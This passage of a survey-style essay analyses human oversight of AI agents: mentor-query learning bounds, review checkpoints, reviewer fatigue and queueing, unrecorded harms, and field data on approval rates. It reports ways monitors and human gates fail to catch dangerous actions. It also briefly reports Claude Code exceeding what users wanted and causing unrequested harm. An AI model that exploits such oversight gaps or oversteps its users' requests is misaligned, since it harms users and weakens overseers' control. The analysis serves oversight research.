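*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, by Maillard and colleagues (2019), lets the agent ask for a different kind of help: a rollout, which is a trial run of a policy the agent specifies, starting from the current state. This seems closer to using a simulator than to asking a person for advice. In a large class of irreversible MDPs, the agent's regret is of order √T and its rollouts contain only on the order of log T steps.

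Those rates depend on the problem because, according to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the bounds include a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of trial runs grow in proportion to T. The method, like Kosoy's, also needs a finite number of states so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier problem in which actions have no lasting effects. In each round, the agent sees some information, such as a patient's test results, and chooses one action. It calculates an upper and a lower estimate of the reward for the action that looks best. If the two estimates differ by at least a threshold Δ, it asks an expert for help. If the estimates are valid and the reward is linear in known features, any action the agent takes without asking is at most Δ worse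 than the best one.

For a fixed threshold, the number of questions grows only like log T. Making the safety standard stricter by halving the threshold roughly quadruples the bound on questions.

Expert mistakes can outweigh the benefit of asking. The paper models an expert who chooses better actions more often but sometimes picks a worse one. Suppose there are three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the expert's "rationality" parameter is 5. The expert then picks the best action 69% of the time and loses about 0.09 on average. The paper's bound on this loss gives 0.013 here, which is too low because the formula uses only the widest possible gap between actions. MixUCB's regret bound is no worse than that of LinUCB, a standard algorithm that never asks, only if the loss is at most of order (number of features)/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With six features and 10,000 rounds, that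 is about 0.06.

In simulations with a noisy expert, the versions of MixUCB that learned from the expert's choices collected less total reward than LinUCB over 300 rounds, but the actions they chose on their own never had the very low rewards that some of LinUCB's actions did. On two medical datasets in which the expert always gave the correct label, these versions did better than LinUCB.

| Method | Regret | Requests for help | Main requirement |
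|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Reliable measure of similarity |
| Kosoy (2019) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | Short list of hypotheses and an advisor who avoids traps |
| Maillard and colleagues | √T | log T | Trial runs and limited harm from irreversible actions |
| MixUCB | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | No lasting effects |

The MixUCB row uses the threshold that gives the best regret bound, and the table omits logarithms in the rows that contain powers of T. The regret figures are not directly comparable because the benchmark is the mentor in the first row and the optimal policy in the second.

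*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the Markov assumption and allows several mentors. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows for a very large loss. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new offers little gain and, under its model, risks that loss. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low, and also at random times, less often as time goes on.

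On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent performs about as well as its best mentor would from the same history. This comparison starts from whatever state the agent has reached, so it doesn't penalize the agent for having entered a trap. A separate safety theorem shows that if an event has a short enough description, the agent's own policy never causes it before a mentor has. For example, if "deleting a live database" is simple enough to describe, the agent won't do it unless a mentor has done it first.

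The mentors' share of control falls slowly. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, the random handovers alone put mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

### Choosing to ask and having to ask

In all these methods, the agent decides when to ask, except for questions at random times, and the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero. A mandatory checkpoint requires review of every action it covers. One might estimate the checkpoint's price by counting the questions a learning agent would save. If each question costs 3, as review does in the running example, mandatory review of a million jobs costs 3 million. An agent that asks T^(3/4) times, the rate for one dimension, would incur a cost of about 95,000. With ten dimensions, the cost would be about 1.6 million.

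These figures differ because of the geometry of the learning problem, not because of anything about review. They are upper bounds on the number of questions, with constants omitted. The value lost by requiring the checkpoint depends on the best values achievable with and without it, and none of the theorems gives either.

They also do not show that an operator can safely drop the checkpoint. An agent with an accurate measure of similarity and a mentor whose policy it can learn will ask for help less and less often with little additional risk. If the measure is wrong, the agent may fail to ask when it needs help. A checkpoint before an action works whether or not the agent recognises the danger.

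The impossibility theorem shows only that some problems require constant questions, and in those problems the mentor's policy has no pattern for an agent to learn. An operator whose reviewers apply a few stable rules faces a much easier problem.

The person's task differs too, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out. A mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas an overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to recognise them. If the overseer recognises every dangerous action, mistakes can become recoverable, because the agent can propose something disastrous, be rejected and try again. Ordinary learning algorithms then become usable even where there would be traps without the overseer. But those algorithms explore by trying everything, so they may propose many disasters. If the overseer misses one disastrous proposal in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 such proposals gets through is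 63%, and it may be higher if the overseer is tired.

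## The human reviewer as part of the model

In the checkpoint models so far, the reviewer has a fixed chance of catching an error, and each review has a fixed cost. For a real person, both depend on how much work the operator sends to review. Even with a perfect reviewer, the operator first has to estimate how many reviews a gate will produce, which takes little effort with records of past work.

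### Counting reviews in a purchasing log

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimate the cost of a gate before anyone deploys an agent. Their identity gives the expected cost of one case:

cost = c_A × E[T] + (c_H − c_A) × Σ D(s) × G(s)

Here T is the number of decisions in the case, c_A is the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, and c_H is the higher cost of a human decision. D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, the occupation measure summed over actions. G(s) is 1 if the gate sends decisions in that state to a person and 0 otherwise. The second term is the extra cost of a human decision times the expected number of visits to gated states. It has the same form as the bounds on a checkpoint's price. Like any forecast from old traffic, it tends to overestimate the price of a neutral check.

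They applied this to a public log of 251,734 purchases by a multinational company, with about 1.6 million events between order and payment. The gate sends a decision to a person if the state has fewer than 50 past examples, if large sums are usually at stake, or if past decisions in that state varied too much. The measure of variation is entropy, which is 2 bits when four next steps are equally common.

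Pal and Bhattacharya used the earliest 80% of cases to build a simulated agent that always picks the most common next step, then ran it on the remaining 50,347 cases. Loosening the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.25 bits cut human decisions per case from 3.02 to 1.90 and the share of cases completed safely from 55.6% to 45.2%. The looser threshold saves about 11 human decisions for each safe completion it loses, so the tighter one is cheaper if a failed case costs more than about 11 times the extra cost of a human decision.

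With the threshold at 2 bits, 72.2% of decisions in the full log could run without review, but only 49.6% of whole cases could, because a case needs a human reviewer if the gate covers any of its decisions. If gated decisions were spread randomly across cases, a case with five decisions would avoid review with probability 0.722^5, or about 20%. The actual share is higher because gated decisions cluster in the same cases.

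At 1.5 bits the gap is much wider, with 53.3% of decisions but only 7.1% of cases running without review. Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the jump between the two settings to 33 states that most purchases pass through, such as the receipt of goods or of an invoice. These states account for 13.4% of decisions in the held-out cases, but 69.1% of those cases visit at least one of them. Adding these states to the gate would take a modest amount of reviewers' time but make over two thirds of purchases wait for a person.

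### The limits of a test on past data

A case counts as safely completed if every decision the agent made alone matched the next step in the log. The test therefore measures agreement with past human decisions, even where those were mistakes or the agent found a better step. The log doesn't show what would have followed a different step, so the test returns the agent to the recorded path each time, and its errors never lead to further problems. Pal and Bhattacharya call the evaluation "imitation-style" and accept that it can't replace a test of a deployed system.

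The test also assumes that every human decision is correct, which favours the tighter gate. If each decision is instead correct with probability r, and every case is assumed to have the average number of human decisions, safe completion is 0.556 × r^3.02 under the tighter gate and 0.452 × r^1.90 under the looser one. At r = 0.95 the tighter gate's lead shrinks from 10.4 percentage points to 6.6, and at about r = 0.83 it disappears.

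### Accuracy that depends on workload

If a reviewer gets worse over the day, the chance that a submitted job leads to an incident depends on how many jobs came before it. A model whose state leaves out that number doesn't have the fixed transition probabilities that the regret bounds for both MDPs and CMDPs require.

One fix is to add the reviewer's workload to the state. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a CMDP in which an agent either classifies an image or passes it to a person. The state contains the image and the number of images the person has already handled, and Lagrange multipliers keep the person's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. The simulated person's accuracy rises over the first few images and then falls along an S-shaped curve. On four image datasets, the method was more accurate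 than methods that assume constant human accuracy. Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the curve from psychology, not from the reviewers in their data, and they assume that the person recovers fully between episodes.

The repair slows learning. Counting workload from 0 to 99 multiplies the number of states by 100, which multiplies a regret bound of order √(SAH³K) by ten. The repair also covers only fatigue that ends with the episode, whereas a reviewer who comes to trust an agent over several months carries that trust from one episode to the next.

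*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies environments whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy the operator deploys. The flow equations then multiply unknown visit counts by transition probabilities that depend on the unknown policy, so Altman's program is generally no longer linear. The paper assumes that when the operator draws a policy at random for each episode, the environment responds to the policy drawn and not to the mixture. That assumption seems wrong for a reviewer's habits, because a reviewer who sees 62.5% of an agent's jobs gets used to that stream as a whole, whichever policy is drawn for a given job.

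Another approach treats the changes as drift. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) considers a learner that can act on only a few of many changing processes at a time. Its regret over T episodes is of order

T^(2/3) × V^(1/3)

where V is the total change in the transition probabilities, and the paper notes that this matches results for MDPs with drifting transitions. If a reviewer's accuracy slips once and then settles, V stays constant and average regret still goes to zero. But if accuracy drops every afternoon and recovers every morning, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound.

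Limits on incidents have the same problem, since the expected number of incidents per submitted job rises as the reviewer tires. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm with regret and positive violation of order √T + C, where C measures how much the losses and constraints change. A few bad afternoons add little to C, but if the reviewer tires every day, C grows in proportion to T.

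### Cases that share a queue

The bounds treat each episode as separate, but jobs that wait for the same reviewer affect one another. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts, where errors that escape the check come back later as extra work. If tasks arrive at random at a rate of a per hour and each takes S hours of human time in total, the average wait is

a × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − a × E[S]))

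Because the formula squares S, a few very long tasks can outweigh many short ones. In one of their examples, manual work takes an hour on average and varies little. AI-assisted work averages 0.85 hours. It usually takes half an hour of checking, but occasionally takes much longer when an error comes back. With one task arriving every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work, even though AI-assisted tasks take less time on average. Above 0.76 tasks per hour, AI-assisted work has the shorter wait, because the team is so busy that the lower average matters more. An error that a reviewer misses in one episode can therefore delay jobs in many later ones.

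Congestion also changes how carefully people should check. With h for the harm from a missed error, Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who minimises total cost examines a draft only if its probability of error is above

θ / (κ × h)

where κ is the rate at which checking finds errors and θ is the cost of the delay that an hour of checking imposes on everything else in the queue. This θ is a shadow price for reviewer time. In a numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer checks fewer borderline drafts just when more of them contain errors, without being lazy or tired. A mandatory gate doesn't prevent this, because a proposal can pass through the review state without anyone examining it.

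*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, concludes that an operator has to set the rule for escalating actions and the number of reviewers together, because the expected wait grows without limit as reviewers approach being fully busy. The framework also treats an escalation as too slow if the wait is longer than the period in which someone could still easily undo the action.

### Harms that nobody records

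Efroni and colleagues' learner observes every cost at every step. But when a human reviewer misses an error, often nobody records an incident, so a learner that relies on incident records counts the job as a success.

Suppose the operator in the review example finds out about only half of all incidents. The learner's estimates then approach 0.05 for acting directly and 0.01 for submitting, instead of 0.10 and 0.02. Always acting directly therefore appears to satisfy a limit of 0.05. The recorded violation is close to zero even though the true incident rate is twice the limit. More episodes make this worse in one respect, because they narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

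*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a related problem in which a human supervisor provides the reward and sometimes leaves. While the supervisor is away, the task stays the same but the agent receives no reward signal. Unlike the learner in the review example, this agent knows when an observation is missing.

Some missed harms are discovered later. A cancer that both readers of a breast scan miss may only be found between screenings, so the MASAI trial also counted these later diagnoses. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where no such follow-up exists, an operator can plant errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs with those awaiting approval and measuring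 how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. Estimating a miss rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points would require nearly 400 planted errors, each of which takes up reviewer time.

### A budget for attention

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) asks how many of a coding agent's actions a guard (an automatic filter) should pass to a human reviewer. Turan chose 125 actions, mainly for their difficulty, and labelled them by hand. The guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

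| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at best share | Missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that these results come from modelling, not from trials with people, and that their shape follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The shape also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, an extra review affects only later ones, so if the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would never increase the number of dangerous actions missed. Full review does worse because harmless actions arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. An operator could avoid much of this loss by collecting a day's proposals and sorting them by risk, but this wouldn't work for an agent that needs an immediate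 answer.

Suppose instead that a reviewer divides a fixed working day among all the jobs. There are 100 jobs a day, half of them payments and half emails, with the incident probabilities of 0.16 and 0.04 from the earlier example. Without review, they cause ten incidents a day on average. The reviewer catches 80% of errors when reviewing 50 jobs, and this rate falls by 0.6 percentage points with each additional job, reaching 50% at 100 jobs. Each review costs 3.

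| Jobs reviewed | Share of errors caught | Incidents prevented | Incidents left | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 payments | 80% | 6.4 | 3.6 | 150 |
| 50 jobs at random | 80% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 150 |
| All 100 jobs | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 300 |

Reviewing everything takes twice as much work as reviewing only the payments and prevents fewer incidents. Checking one email in addition to the 50 payments prevents about 0.032 incidents, but it also lowers the catch rate on the payments by 0.6 percentage points. Since the payments would cause eight incidents without review, the lower catch rate lets through another 0.048. At this workload, only a job with an incident probability above about 6% is worth adding.

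If a second reviewer joins and each person reviews 50 jobs, they catch 80% of all errors and leave two incidents. Compared with reviewing the payments alone, this costs another 150 and prevents another 1.6 incidents, or about 94 per incident prevented. Universal review then becomes worth it if the harm from an incident exceeds about 94.

### Field evidence on approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. The 97% proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were dangerous. But the higher rejection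 rate for plans suggests that people review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

An experiment in the same announcement gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, with a rejection rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Accuracy fell with load, as the models assume, but most testers failed to reject the command even early in a session, so Turan's assumption that reviewers start out perfectly reliable is much too generous.

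An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Humans caught only six that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the rate to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These users chose their own mode, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

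Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the tenth of reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer rather than because people read it more slowly.

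Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the agents received updates during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, some of the extra approvals were justified. The reviewers whose approval rates rose also commented less, which could mean either that they were checking less carefully or that the code was better and needed fewer comments.

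Two laboratory studies suggest that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many errors they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some misread evidence of the defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

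### The case for reviewing everything

Selective review depends on a reliable estimate of risk. In the example with payments and emails, reviewing half the jobs beats reviewing them all only if that half contains at least 62.5% of the errors. Payments make up half the jobs and contain 80% of the errors. If the selection system mistook 15 payments for emails and sent 15 emails to review in their place, the reviewed half would contain 62% of the errors, and universal review would prevent slightly more incidents.

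Real selection systems make such mistakes. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and it recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Turan's set of difficult actions, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly everything.

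People may not agree on which actions are risky either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than that, but an auditor needs an accepted answer to check whether a selection rule picks the right actions. The jobs that the rule leaves out are not reviewed, so its mistakes there stay hidden unless the operator checks a random sample of those jobs.

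A uniform rule is much easier to audit, because an inspector only has to confirm that every action in the log has an approval. This matters where the law requires oversight. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and detect and address anomalies. But an approval record shows only that someone clicked to approve, and 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. An inspector would also need to know how often reviewers catch planted errors.

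An operator can keep a uniform rule and limit the workload instead. *Flow-by-Flow* looks for limits on reviewers' load that don't depend on judging content, and notes that counting submissions isn't enough, since a patent application with fifty claims takes far longer to examine than one with three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would have the operator slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers whenever the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain. It also accepts automatic approval for low-risk, reversible actions, and keeps human review for irreversible or unfamiliar actions and those with serious consequences.

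In the example, five incidents remain when one person reviews 100 jobs a day. Capping the agent at 50 jobs a day, drawn evenly from payments and emails, and reviewing all of them would leave one. At a reward of 7 per reviewed job, the cap loses 350 a day, or 87.5 for each incident prevented. Hiring a second reviewer would keep all 100 jobs and leave two incidents, so the cap makes most sense where qualified reviewers are hard to find.
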